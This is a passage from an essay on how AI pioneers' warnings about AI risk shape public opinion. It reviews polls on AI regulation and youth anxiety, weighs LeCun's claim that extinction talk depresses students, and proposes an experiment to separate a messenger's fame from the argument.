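
Support for AI rules stays high when pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It also found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS reports that very few Americans want AI stopped altogether, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. The country can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China slows down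 too, which would require the kind of agreement Bengio recommends and Hassabis calls difficult.

### LeCun's depressed students

LeCun complained to Axios that warnings of job losses and extinction have depressed a small proportion of high-school students. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, found no research on how warnings of mass job losses affect high-school students. The closest data came from a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier.

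Other polls also show young people becoming more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) measures whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in June 2026, and the share who were more excited fell from 25 to 11 percent, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026).

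These surveys measure attitudes to AI, not mental health. Someone can be angry about AI without being depressed, and Gallup's figure combines anger with anxiety. Jobs seem to trouble the young more than extinction does. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about work. If worry about jobs is upsetting students, LeCun's complaint applies more to company heads who predict mass unemployment than to Bengio.

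In YouGov's April survey, too, young adults were not the most frightened group. Twenty percent of those aged 18 to 29 said advances in AI made them feel scared, compared with 24 percent of those over 65. The younger group was far more likely to feel excited (22 percent against 5 percent) and slightly more likely to feel overwhelmed (18 percent against 14 percent). Apart from the gap in excitement, these differences are small for a group of 283 people.

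None of this refutes LeCun, because his claim is about a small proportion of students. If talk of extinction had made 2 percent of students depressed, a survey of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and it couldn't easily show whether the warnings had made them depressed or whether depressed teenagers read more gloomy news. Testing his claim would require following the same school-age children over time, measuring depression with a standard questionnaire and recording what they read and watched. Until someone does that, his claim is plausible for some students, but the proportion affected remains unmeasured.

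### How to isolate the pioneers' effect

Researchers could measure the effect of Hinton's fame by giving people the same warning and changing only who delivers it. One group would see a clip of Hinton with his usual introduction as a Nobel laureate and "godfather of AI". A second would read or hear the same words from an unnamed professor, a third would get them from the head of an AI company, and a fourth would see Hinton followed by LeCun's reply. A fifth would watch something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the second would show the effect of Hinton's name, and comparing the second with the fifth would show the effect of the argument.

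*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study with part of this design. The study randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, by Bill Joy or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. But each passage makes a different argument, so a difference between groups could come from the author or the argument. Experts may also react differently from television viewers.

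Each group would need about 1,600 people to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in concern from 45 percent without a warning to 50 percent with one. Detecting a three-point rise would take about 4,300 per group, and the difference between two messengers is likely to be smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. Five groups of 4,300 would total 21,500 people, roughly the size of YouGov's April 2023 poll. The researchers would need to contact them again after a month, and perhaps after three months, to see whether the effect lasted. They should ask separately about concern, where AI ranks among other issues, and support for particular rules, since a warning could change any one of these and not the others.

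An experiment now couldn't recreate spring 2023, when many viewers were hearing a leading scientist warn of human extinction for the first time. For past interviews, the best substitute would be a survey already under way at the time of the broadcast, so that researchers could compare people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. This works only if no other major news breaks around the same time. CBS broadcast Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview the day after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and his *Newsnight* interview came the day after Coxon's resignation.

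A study of viewers would also miss people whom the warnings reached indirectly. A few days after Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the public that his government was looking at the risk "very carefully". If the warnings led officials to act, they could have affected millions of people who never saw an interview or changed their answers to pollsters.
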